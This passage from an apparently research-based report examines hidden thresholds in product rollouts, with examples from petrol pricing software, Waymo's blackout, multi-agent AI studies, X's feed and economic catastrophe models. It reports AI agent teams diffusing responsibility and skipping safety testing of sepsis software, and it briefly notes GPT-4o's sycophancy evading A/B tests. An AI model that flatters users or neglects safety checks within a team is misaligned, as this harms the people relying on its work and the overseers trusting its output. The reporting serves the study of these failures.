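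Stations don't announce that they use the software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in behavior. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked for abrupt changes in four behaviors, such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. It classified the roughly 20 percent of stations where at least two of these changed within four weeks as adopters. Stations that choose the software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so the team predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted. This works only if adoption by the brand affects a station's margins through the software and not, say, through a new pricing strategy introduced at the same time.

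Adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher where all the stations had adopted than where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated the average increase at 9 percent and the increase in two-station markets at 28 percent, so the sizes of the increases are less certain than the pattern. In fully adopting markets, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little reason to cut its price if it expects rivals to match the cut at once. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

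Suppose a country has 5,000 towns with two stations each, and margins rise by 40 percent only where both adopt. If a share p of stations adopts at random, the average rise is 40p² percent.

| Share of stations adopting | Towns where both adopt | Average rise in margins |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.004% |
| 10% | 50 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1,250 | 10% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 40% |

A 1 percent trial would probably include at most one town where both stations had the software. The trial would also have to last long enough for the software to learn to keep prices high. The researchers hypothesized that this took about a year, according to econlife (2020), an economics blog.

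The German evidence points to a threshold within each local market, since the last station to adopt triggers the whole increase. But the national average in the example rises smoothly, because towns cross their thresholds at different times. A regulator who watched only that average might never learn that drivers in some towns were already paying the full increase.

### Robotaxis that all asked for help at once

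On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. This is a sensible precaution for one car, but that evening so many cars were sending requests that some stood still at junctions and added to the traffic jams.

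Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to California's transport regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area. Lights had begun to fail by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day. The company counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96 percent of these stops.

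The simplest queueing formula shows how this can happen suddenly. If remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and requests arrive at random at an average rate of r a minute, the average time to an answer is 1/(20 − r) minutes. That is 6 seconds at 10 requests a minute and 30 seconds at 18. At 25 requests a minute the queue never settles. It grows by 5 every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the newest will wait a quarter of an hour. (These rates are invented.)

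A trial with 1 percent of the fleet, or about eight cars, would not have strained a full-sized remote team. Waymo had a similar experience before the blackout. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages.

This is the best evidence of a true threshold among the four cases, because the trouble began hours after the lights failed and there is a clear mechanism. It is not conclusive, because Waymo's answer to the regulator does not give the number of requests or remote workers, and evening traffic may have made the junctions harder. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology law, also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the jam may have been partly self-reinforcing.

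Capacity thresholds are unusual because a small test can reveal them if the company shrinks the capacity along with the rollout. Eight cars served by 1 percent of the usual remote staff would overload those workers at roughly the same number of requests per worker as the full fleet would. Waymo could also have simulated a citywide blackout without putting any cars on the road. In an interview with Fortune (2025), self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software.

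Such a test has to include every capacity the system depends on. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and in at least one case emergency workers waited on hold for 53 minutes. Testing only the cars and their remote helpers would not have revealed that problem.

### AI agents in groups

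An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a booking system or a computer's command line. Developers usually test agents one at a time, but people increasingly give them work that other people's agents also affect. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one for each person. The study used four simulated settings and 77 scenarios, and the teams did worse in every setting.

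In one setting, 4, 8 or 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent scored 64 percent and a team whose members could message each other scored 30 percent. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the single agent scored 32 percent and the team 12 percent.

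As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 but rose from 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol. This looks more like responsibility spreading thinner than a jump at some critical size. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so harder scenarios may explain part of the decline in the share of active agents.

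If 1 percent of researchers got an agent at random, an agent in a group of 16 would have an 86 percent chance (0.99¹⁵) of being the only one. A pilot of that size would mostly show how well one agent works among people.

Better instructions can remove some of these failures. In a simulated clinic, agents for 17 to 52 patients competed for appointments. Opus 5 teams booked an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who was displaced in 70.5 percent of cases, compared with 84.3 percent for a single agent. After Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the teams reached 95.3 percent. The number of agents had not changed, so group size alone did not make the original shortfall unavoidable.

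Agents can also fail together when they share a single goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They wanted the software to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, and nobody else, would cost $1,445 per patient. The researchers could therefore see which target the single agent and the team each sacrificed.

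Software built by teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor guide to its gap on another.

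Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, to notice missed cases and to try to fix them. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the gap by 84 percent and left it statistically insignificant. An AI model labelled the behaviours from transcripts and had to quote evidence for each label, but it was first told how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the whole team a written safety specification. But the study compared single agents only with teams of nine, or of eleven or twelve in a separate task of writing consulting proposals. Its results therefore can't show whether safety declines gradually between one agent and nine or drops at a particular team size.

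In some groups, the average behaviour of individual agents is almost no help in predicting the group's result. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs, depending on how they divided their requests between resources. Each agent saw a number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for each member. Agents running a model called Sol requested resource A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. However, 9 of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs when the numbers differed, and none did when the numbers were the same. Agents with identical inputs tend to make the same choice, which affects the result only when several agents are choosing.

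### Testing whole markets at different levels of adoption

A trial that treats whole communities can expose a threshold that a thinly spread rollout misses, and all four effects can appear in a trial that treats whole markets. In the petrol example, the 100 stations in a 1 percent trial could be all the stations in 50 towns, and margins there would then rise by 40 percent.

As with communities, a test market has to contain most of the people who affect each other. For petrol that may be a town, and for robotaxis it may be a city with its own remote workers. A test in Poland might show how Polish political parties adapt, since most of their followers are presumably there. It would show less about BuzzFeed, whose readers live in many countries.

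Whole-market trials also have far fewer units to compare. Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, give the example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries, which has an effective sample of at most 100 if it assigns changes by country. With 50 countries in each arm (n = 50), the smallest detectable effect, δ, is about 0.57σ under the usual rule n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the country averages.

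Comparing full adoption with none also doesn't show how effects change at the levels in between. A *randomized saturation design* can show this by varying the share of people treated in each market. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) defines it as a design in which the experimenter first randomly assigns each market a share, then randomly selects that share of its people for treatment. According to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), Baird, Bohren, McIntosh and Özler's 2018 analysis treats a general version in which each market's share comes from a probability distribution.

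The design makes three comparisons possible at each share:

- Treated people with untreated people in the same market, which is the ordinary A/B difference.
- Untreated people with people in markets where nobody got the change, which shows how the change affects those who don't have it.
- Everyone in the market with everyone in an untouched market, which gives the total effect at that share.

In the 20-contact example, if everyone's contacts were in the same market as them, a test with markets at 0, 25 and 50 percent adoption would have shown harm to 0, 10 and 87 percent of people, respectively.

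*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of intensive job counselling for young French graduates that used the design. The researchers randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to have 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers offered counselling. After eight months, those offered it were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than untreated people in the same areas. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference, and the programme would have looked successful. But the untreated people were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas without the programme. Those offered counselling were only about 0.4 points more likely to have one than people in areas without the programme.

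The loss of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10 percent level, so its size is uncertain. The loss was 7.7 points where competition for jobs was strongest, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network to which the investigators belong. The gains of those offered counselling disappeared within a year.

Even this large experiment could not establish how the effect on untreated people changes with the share treated. Crépon and colleagues expected untreated people to do worse where more of their competitors had counselling, but they found no detectable difference between markets with different treated shares and suggest that the experiment may have lacked the power to find one. Five equal groups would contain 47 markets each, enough to detect a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations between any two. Only about a third of those offered counselling enrolled, so enrolment ranged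 from 0 to about 35 percent of eligible job seekers, and the experiment could not have revealed a threshold above that range.

The design is also less suited to estimating the effect of a full launch. *Causal clustering* (2023) shows that mixing treated and untreated people within markets adds bias to estimates of that effect, so comparing fully treated markets with untreated ones is usually better. A company that suspects a threshold needs markets where only some people are treated, but it also needs enough markets at 0 and 100 percent.

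AI agents are the easiest of the four cases to test this way, because researchers can create as many separate groups as they can afford. They could run the same scenarios with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents and look for a jump, which would avoid the problem of using different scenarios for different group sizes. This would be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

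### What small changes to a market can show

A company with only one market can still learn by changing it slightly. Suppose a ride-hailing platform wants to know how many more hours its drivers would work if it raised their pay. Suppose also that each driver's hours are proportional to expected earnings (pay per trip times number of trips) and that the total number of trips is fixed.

If the platform raises pay by 10 percent for a few drivers, they work 10 percent more. If it raises everyone's pay by 10 percent, the extra hours leave fewer trips per hour worked, which reduces the incentive to work. With the number of trips fixed, total hours S satisfy S ∝ pay × (trips / S), so S grows with the square root of pay. The full launch therefore increases hours by only 4.9 percent, about half of what the small trial suggested. The error can be much larger, as in work on tuition subsidies by Heckman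 and colleagues, cited by Wager and Xu, where ignoring such feedback made estimates wrong by a factor of about ten.

Wager and Xu's solution combines a very small experiment with a model of the market. The platform gives each driver a tiny random increase or decrease in pay. The changes cancel out on average, so total supply barely moves. Comparing the two groups shows how strongly an individual driver responds, and the model then converts this into the market-wide response. In the example, if a 1 percent rise in one driver's earnings per trip increases that driver's hours by e percent, a 1 percent rise for everyone increases total hours by e/(1 + e) percent. With e = 1, this is half a percent, which matches the square root.

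This approach works because drivers affect one another only through one known quantity, the total supply of driving. In *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, Munro, Wager and Xu (2021) extend it to markets where people interact through prices. An ordinary randomized trial can correctly estimate the direct effect on people who get the change. Estimating the indirect effect through prices also requires knowing how supply and demand respond to prices, which Munro, Wager and Xu estimate with an additional experimental design.

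The result is the slope of the curve at the market's current position. A platform can improve pay efficiently by taking a small step in the better direction, measuring the slope again and repeating. But the slope does not show how far the curve continues in the same direction. Curves A and B, for example, have the same slope at every dose below 0.4. Suppose a rival platform will close once it has lost 70 percent of its drivers, and the remaining company can then cut everyone's pay. The company cannot find that point from how drivers respond to a few cents more today, unless its model already includes the rival's finances.

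### One population and no copy

Whole-market tests require several separate markets, but some effects occur in a single market that everyone shares. If publishers write for a worldwide audience, no group of readers has its own supply of posts. A global financial market in which most traders use similar AI models may also have no separate parts to compare. In such cases, a company can observe the market before and after a launch, but not with and without the change at the same time.

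Comparing the two periods is unreliable because other things change too. Hagey and Horwitz cite research by the firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish public Facebook pages about social and political debate rose 43 percent in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Facebook's new ranking arrived a few months into that period. It may have caused part of the increase, but the figures don't show how much was due to the ranking and how much to the Catalan crisis.

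Switching the change on and off several times would help if people responded quickly and returned to their old behaviour each time. Publishers who need months to adapt would barely react to weekly switches, and a trial of pricing software that needs a year to learn would have to last many years. If behaviour didn't fully revert when the change was switched off (hysteresis), the first "on" period would also contaminate every later "off" period.

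The remaining evidence comes from smaller populations and from models of the mechanism. A test in one country may show that publishers adapt, and a simulation may show how fast a queue grows. Both rely on the whole world behaving like the smaller case, which no experiment can check before the launch. A launch to a billion users would make each measurement very precise but would still provide only one observation of an effect that involves all of them together.

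## Probing when the threshold may be irreversible

Rolling back a product change may not undo its effects on users. An experiment on the social network X found evidence of such lasting effects. Economists, working mainly on climate change and epidemics, have studied how far to raise a dose when crossing an unknown threshold causes permanent damage, and how waiting between increases helps when the damage appears late.

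### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the study.

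About three-quarters of them had already been using the algorithmic feed, so random assignment created two experiments. One switched the algorithm on for some people who had not been using it, and the other switched it off for some who had. In each, the comparison group stayed on its earlier feed. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
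|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.124 | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | −0.004 | +0.002 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. The effects were modest. For example, 25 percent of the people whose algorithm was switched on called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those whose algorithm stayed off.

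If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the combined measure would have fallen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.017, give or take about 0.04, so the data rule out a full reversal within seven weeks.

Changes in the accounts people followed may explain this. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations. People who were switched to it began to follow a larger number of conservative activists. Their chronological feeds, which depend only on the accounts they follow, then contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who lost the algorithm kept following the accounts they had found earlier, so they still saw much of the same material.

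A test that removes a change can show no effect even if introducing the change had a large one. This may explain why a study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The same problem affects Facebook's one-month test of undoing parts of its 2018 ranking change.

The X experiment is good evidence of persistence, but not conclusive evidence of hysteresis, because no participant went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. The people who gained the algorithm and the people who lost it had also chosen different feeds beforehand. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and keener on news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it.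 A more direct test would have returned the group that gained the algorithm to the chronological feed and kept measuring, as Google did in its studies of adverts.

It is also unclear how long the shift lasts. Two of the experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) point out that seven weeks cannot show what happens over years. The experiment compared only two settings, on and off, so it provides no evidence about a threshold. Whether a move towards conservative opinions is a loss depends on one's politics, and the experiment detected no effect on users' well-being.

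### Withdrawing a model that people rely on

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from most ChatGPT users. According to the release notes quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), old conversations with GPT-4o would automatically continue in GPT-5. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 11.3 percent of posts on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum in the week after the launch concerned GPT-4o's removal and the loss of control.

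*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing under a protest slogan, so they show what kinds of attachment existed but not how common they were.

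OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. The company retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day. But OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, so that figure doesn't show that the other users had stopped missing it.

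In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that people had used for only a few days and were complaining about. In August it withdrew a model that had been available for 15 months. A change may therefore be easy to undo early in a trial but hard to undo later, even though the technical work is the same.

### When a crossed threshold shows at once

In economic models of unknown thresholds, a planner usually benefits from raising a dose, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but may trigger a catastrophe by raising it too far. Let F(x) be the planner's probability, before taking any steps, that the threshold lies at or below dose x. (This is not the outcome curve F(p) from staged rollouts.) In the simplest models, crossing the threshold causes a catastrophe immediately, so if the planner reaches x and nothing happens, the threshold must be higher than x.

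Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first step, from 0 to 0.1, has a 10 percent chance of crossing it. After safely reaching 0.4, the planner knows the threshold lies between 0.4 and 1, so the next step of 0.1 has a 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent, chance of crossing it. With steps of equal size, each safe step raises the risk of the next. The risk still rises if there is a 50 percent chance that no threshold exists, from 5 percent for the first step to 6.25 percent for the step after 0.4.

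Taking smaller steps does not reduce the total risk. Raising the dose from 0 to 0.4 in one step leaves a 60 percent chance of survival. In four steps of 0.1, the chances of surviving each step are 90, 88.9, 87.5 and 85.7 percent, which multiply to the same 60 percent. Small steps help when the planner can undo the damage, when the damage depends on how far the dose overshoots the threshold, or when something other than the catastrophe itself gives warning.

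In these models, a dose provides new information about the threshold only if it is higher than any tried before. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) studies the equivalent problem for a planner who draws down a reserve, such as a fishery, that collapses below some unknown level. While the reserve stays above its lowest level so far, the planner runs no risk of crossing the threshold and learns nothing more about where it is.

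The planner needs a rule for when to stop. One ingredient is the *hazard rate*, h(x) = f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where f is the probability density of the threshold. It is the chance of crossing per unit of extra dose, given survival so far. The other ingredients are g(x), the gain per unit from keeping the dose slightly higher forever, and L(x), the loss from a catastrophe at dose x. The planner should keep raising the dose until

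g(x) = h(x) × L(x)

Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel established this kind of result in 1994. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) proves it under weaker assumptions.

Suppose that g(x) = 100(1 − x), so extra dose becomes less valuable as x rises. Suppose also that the threshold is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the hazard rate 1/(1 − x). If the loss is 25 at every dose, the planner stops at 0.5. If it is 64, the planner stops at 0.2, and if it is 100 or more, the planner should never start.

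A planner who has already reached 0.7 without a catastrophe should stay there, even though it would have been wrong to go that far deliberately. The risk of reaching 0.7 has passed, so lowering the dose would give up benefits without making anything safer. This holds only if the effects of crossing a threshold appear immediately.

### When the catastrophe comes later

Liski and Salanié separate the moment a dose triggers a catastrophe from the moment the catastrophe happens. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. When the first crack appears, the skater can still turn back towards the shore, and the harm depends on how far away the shore is when the ice breaks. But in their model, the planner cannot observe the trigger and learns of it only if the catastrophe happens.

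The probability of having seen no catastrophe by time t has two parts. One is the probability that the threshold lies above the highest dose so far. The other is the probability that the planner has crossed the threshold but the delay hasn't ended yet. After a single jump to a dose with prior probability F of being at or beyond the threshold, the *survival probability* is

p(t) = 1 − F + F × exp(−t/m)

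where m is the mean delay. The formula assumes that a triggered catastrophe is equally likely to strike in any week, however long it has been pending. The *legacy* is the second part's share of the total:

legacy(t) = F × exp(−t/m) / (1 − F + F × exp(−t/m))

For a 20 percent prior chance of having crossed, the legacy falls as follows.

| Time since the jump | Legacy if the mean delay is one year | Legacy if the mean delay is five years |
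|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One week | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Three months | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| One year | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Three years | 1.2% | 12.1% |

A week without trouble therefore provides almost no reassurance. If the planner does not know the mean delay, the legacy falls even more slowly. Suppose the planner initially considers mean delays of one year and five years equally likely. After three quiet years, the legacy is 7 percent, and if the jump did trigger a catastrophe, there is a 92 percent chance that the mean delay is five years. If every catastrophe arrives exactly a year after it is triggered, the first 11 quiet months provide no reassurance.

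Two planners at the same dose can also have very different legacies. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the mean delay is one year, and both planners are at 0.4. The legacy is 3 percent for a planner who jumped there three years ago and about 40 percent for one who did so last week. Assessing the danger therefore requires knowing the dates of past increases as well as the current dose.

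Waiting does not stop a catastrophe that is already under way, but it can limit the damage. Suppose a company gives a feature to 10 percent of its users, with a 20 percent chance of triggering a harm that later hits everyone who has the feature at that time. If the company expands to all users after a week, the chance that this harm strikes after the expansion is 19.6 percent. Waiting a year reduces the chance to 7.4 percent, and waiting three years reduces it to 1 percent. These figures leave out any new harm that the expansion itself may trigger. If the damage did not depend on how many people had the feature, waiting would not limit it.

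### When a high legacy calls for more caution, and when for less

Liski and Salanié show that a planner who suspects a pending catastrophe should be more careful only if lowering the dose would reduce the damage.

They start with the two extremes. If the planner knows that a catastrophe is pending, the chance of triggering one no longer matters. The only reason to limit the dose is that a higher one would make the damage worse, at a rate L′(x). If the planner knows that no catastrophe is pending, the reason to stop is the risk h(x) × L(x) of triggering one. Weighting these two considerations by the legacy, π, gives the stopping condition for a planner who does not know:

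g(x) = k × [(1 − π) × h(x) × L(x) + π × L′(x)]

The factor k discounts the damage because it comes later. It equals r/(r + ρ), where ρ is the yearly discount rate and r is the yearly rate at which a pending catastrophe occurs, which is 1/m for a mean delay of m years. With a discount rate of 5 percent, k is 0.95 for a mean delay of one year and 0.5 for a mean delay of 20 years.

In one version of the numerical example, the loss rises only slightly with the dose, from 25 at a dose of 0 to 30 at full dose, and the mean delay is one year. A planner with no legacy stops at 0.49. One who arrives at the stopping point with a legacy of 20 percent stops at 0.54, and one with a legacy of 50 percent stops at 0.62. If a catastrophe were certain, the target would be 0.95. The more likely it is that the damage is already on its way, the less there is to lose by taking another step, so a higher legacy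 makes the planner less cautious, an effect Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

If the loss is instead 100 times the dose at the moment the catastrophe strikes, the ranking reverses. The target is 0.39 when the planner knows that nothing is pending and 0.05 when a catastrophe is certain. If the legacy is high enough, the planner now lowers the dose to limit the damage. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks and the planner raises the dose again. A planner who had once reached 0.6 would eventually return to 0.6 but go no further.

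The legacy needed to justify cutting back depends on the gain the planner gives up. In Liski and Salanié's model of a carbon budget, each extra unit of emissions brings a fixed gain and adds a fixed amount to the eventual damage. If the gain is 60 and the added damage is 100, or 95 after discounting, a planner who has already exceeded the ideal budget should cut back only when the legacy is above 63 percent.

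Their epidemic model illustrates both cases. The dose is the number of infected people, and the catastrophe is a collapse of the health system. In one simulation, the planner prioritizes the economy, and infections stabilize at 50 if no collapse is pending and at 110 if collapse is certain. In another, the planner puts more weight on preventing deaths, and any legacy at all leads to a complete lockdown, followed by a gradual return to the original infection level if no collapse occurs.

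Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden was more lenient during Covid-19 than Finland and Norway. On their account, Swedish officials thought the catastrophe was already under way, while the other two governments hoped to prevent it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their theorems, in which a planner imposes an early lockdown when the legacy is high. Different views about whether a lockdown would save lives could explain the contrast just as well.

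Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a planner who can slow the rise of the dose but never lower it. Crossing the threshold is again invisible, but it raises the rate of catastrophe from zero to a constant level, and a catastrophe ends all future benefits. When the only question is whether the planner had already crossed a threshold at the start, their formula for the planner's belief matches the one for the legacy after a single jump.

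In one of their examples, the action with the greatest immediate benefit is 2 units of dose per unit of time. A planner who knows the threshold lies ahead, at a total dose of 10, starts at 0.59. A planner who thinks there is a 90 percent chance of having already crossed it, and a 10 percent chance that it lies at 10, starts at 1.85. Liski and Salanié found the same fatalism, and it makes sense here because the dose can't be lowered to limit the damage.

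But the second planner then becomes more cautious. After about 4.9 units of time without a catastrophe, the probability that the threshold has already been crossed has fallen from 90 percent to about 6 percent, and the second planner's action drops below the first planner's. This is because there is probably still something to protect, and the second planner's faster start has left less room before the possible threshold. In this model, a quiet stage of a rollout can therefore be a reason to slow down, although companies usually treat it as a reason to speed up.

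Guillouet and Martimort also find that a planner who cannot see when the threshold is crossed acts more boldly once almost certain of having crossed it. If the crossing were visible as it happened, the planner would stay cautious right up to the highest possible threshold. Being unable to see it therefore changes behaviour most when the planner has little hope left that the threshold lies ahead.

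### What safe-exploration algorithms assume

In the economic models, a safe result at one dose shows only that the threshold is above that dose, so a slightly higher dose could still cross it. Safe-exploration algorithms instead assume that nearby doses have similar effects. Sui and colleagues introduced a well-known example, SafeOpt, in 2015 to find the best setting of a system without trying any that perform below a required level.

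SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe. It uses measurements to estimate how performance varies and how uncertain each estimate is. It also needs an upper bound, s, on how steeply performance can change. When applied to divergence, if measurements at dose x show that divergence is at most u, then divergence at another dose x′ is at most u + s × |x′ − x|. If this is within the permitted limit, the algorithm treats x′ as safe to test, and the new measurement may establish that further doses are safe.

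Curves A and B from the start of the report show why the limit on steepness is essential. Both have a divergence of 0.1x at doses x up to 0.4, but above that curve B is 0.8 higher than curve A. Suppose the company permits a divergence of up to 0.5, measures exactly and assumes that the slope is never more than 1, which is ten times the slope of curve A. It can then approve every dose up to 0.5 based only on the reading of zero at dose 0. If curve B is the true one, the divergence at dose 0.5 is 0.85.

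No value of s would be high enough for curve B, because a true jump is infinitely steep. If the jump were instead a steep rise between 0.40 and 0.41, an s of about 80 would be enough. The algorithm would then advance in steps of about 0.006 and stop safely partway up the rise. It would need about 67 steps to reach 0.4, which would take more than five years at one reading a month.

Some later versions of SafeOpt replace the explicit limit on steepness with a statistical model of how closely results at neighbouring doses resemble each other. This model also assumes smoothness, and data from low doses cannot verify that assumption at higher ones. The guarantee is therefore useful when engineers understand the system well enough to set the limit, as they might for the speed of a motor, but much weaker when they suspect a threshold of unknown steepness. It also assumes that each measurement captures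 the harm before the next step, so harm that takes a long time to appear would undermine the guarantee even on a smooth curve.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Some systems do give a general warning before they tip. Near certain kinds of threshold, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call *critical slowing down*. In a simple model, a disturbance shrinks by a factor a in each period while new random noise arrives:

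disturbance next period = a × disturbance now + noise

Half of a disturbance is gone after one period when a is 0.5, but this takes more than 13 periods when a is 0.95. The variance of the disturbances equals the noise variance divided by 1 − a², so it grows from 1.3 to about 10 times the noise variance. An observer who does not know where the threshold is can therefore look for larger swings and for readings that increasingly resemble the ones just before them.

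The queue for Waymo's remote workers could give this kind of warning. In the example where workers could answer 20 requests a minute, a random bulge in the queue takes roughly half a minute to fade when 10 requests arrive per minute, but about 19 minutes when 18 arrive. If demand rose slowly over several weeks, staff could notice the queue taking longer to clear. But in a power cut, requests can jump past capacity in one evening, before anyone notices a slower recovery. A large enough shock can push a system over a threshold even if it recovers quickly from small disturbances.

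Other thresholds involve no loss of stability, so there is nothing to slow down. In the example where people suffer harm once 8 of their 20 contacts have a change, without contagion, each person simply switches from unharmed to harmed. Before the switch there is no weakening recovery to measure. (The early rise in cases can still be a warning.)

A rollout may also move too quickly for anyone to measure recovery. If a is 0.5, estimates from 100 readings at a constant dose are typically off by about 0.09. With one reading a day over a five-day rollout, the typical error would be about 0.4, and the dose would be changing as well. There can also be false alarms, because swings can grow when outside noise increases, for example during an election campaign.

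A signal based on the specific mechanism can work better, but only if researchers already know what to look for. One example is the internal feature that rose before models showed emergent misalignment.

### How well the theory fits proxies

Developers can test stronger optimization in a laboratory and discard the damaged models, but withdrawing a launched product may not undo its effects on users' habits, skills and relationships. The theory of unknown thresholds is therefore most relevant to these lasting effects and to the share of people a change reaches.

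A delay is plausible here too, because people need time to lose a skill, come to depend on a chatbot or reorganize their work around it. The date of the last increase therefore matters as well as its size. The exponential formula is less realistic, because such harms usually take time to build up. This makes a first few weeks without visible harm even less reassuring than the table suggests.

Another assumption is that the planner will notice a catastrophe when it occurs. OpenAI's A/B test did not reveal the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Suppose a company has a 20 percent prior chance of having crossed the threshold, the mean delay is one year, and there is only a 50 percent chance that the company would ever notice the harm. After three years without any sign of trouble, the chance of having crossed is still 11.6 percent, compared with 1.2 percent if the company would certainly notice. With a 50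 percent chance of noticing, the chance of having crossed never falls below 11.1 percent, however long the company waits.

The models also assume that the threshold is fixed and that crossing it depends only on the highest dose so far. Under these assumptions, a planner who briefly tries a high dose, then retreats and waits, can learn as much about the threshold as one who stays at that dose. For proxies, these assumptions will often be wrong. A one-day launch to everyone would not test what happens after publishers have spent a year adapting to a new ranking. A dose that was safe last year may be unsafe once competitors have launched similar products or the underlying model has changed. When a change has several parts, their combination can be untested even if each part is at a dose that has been tried before.

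The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Liski and Salanié's planner counts all the gains and losses, whereas a company keeps much of the gain from a wider launch and may bear little of the damage. It would then stop too late, even with accurate beliefs. When several companies push the same population towards a common threshold, each company's steps add to a shared legacy. Liski and Salanié report that, when their model is extended to two countries, one country's commitment to stop emitting can induce the other to stop as well.

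The prior probability F is the hardest input to estimate. The example assumed 20 percent, but a prior of 2 percent would reduce the legacy after one year from 8.4 percent to 0.7 percent. Nobody has a large collection of past thresholds in proxy divergence to estimate F from, so it has to come mostly from knowledge of the mechanism, such as how many of a person's contacts must change before that person does.

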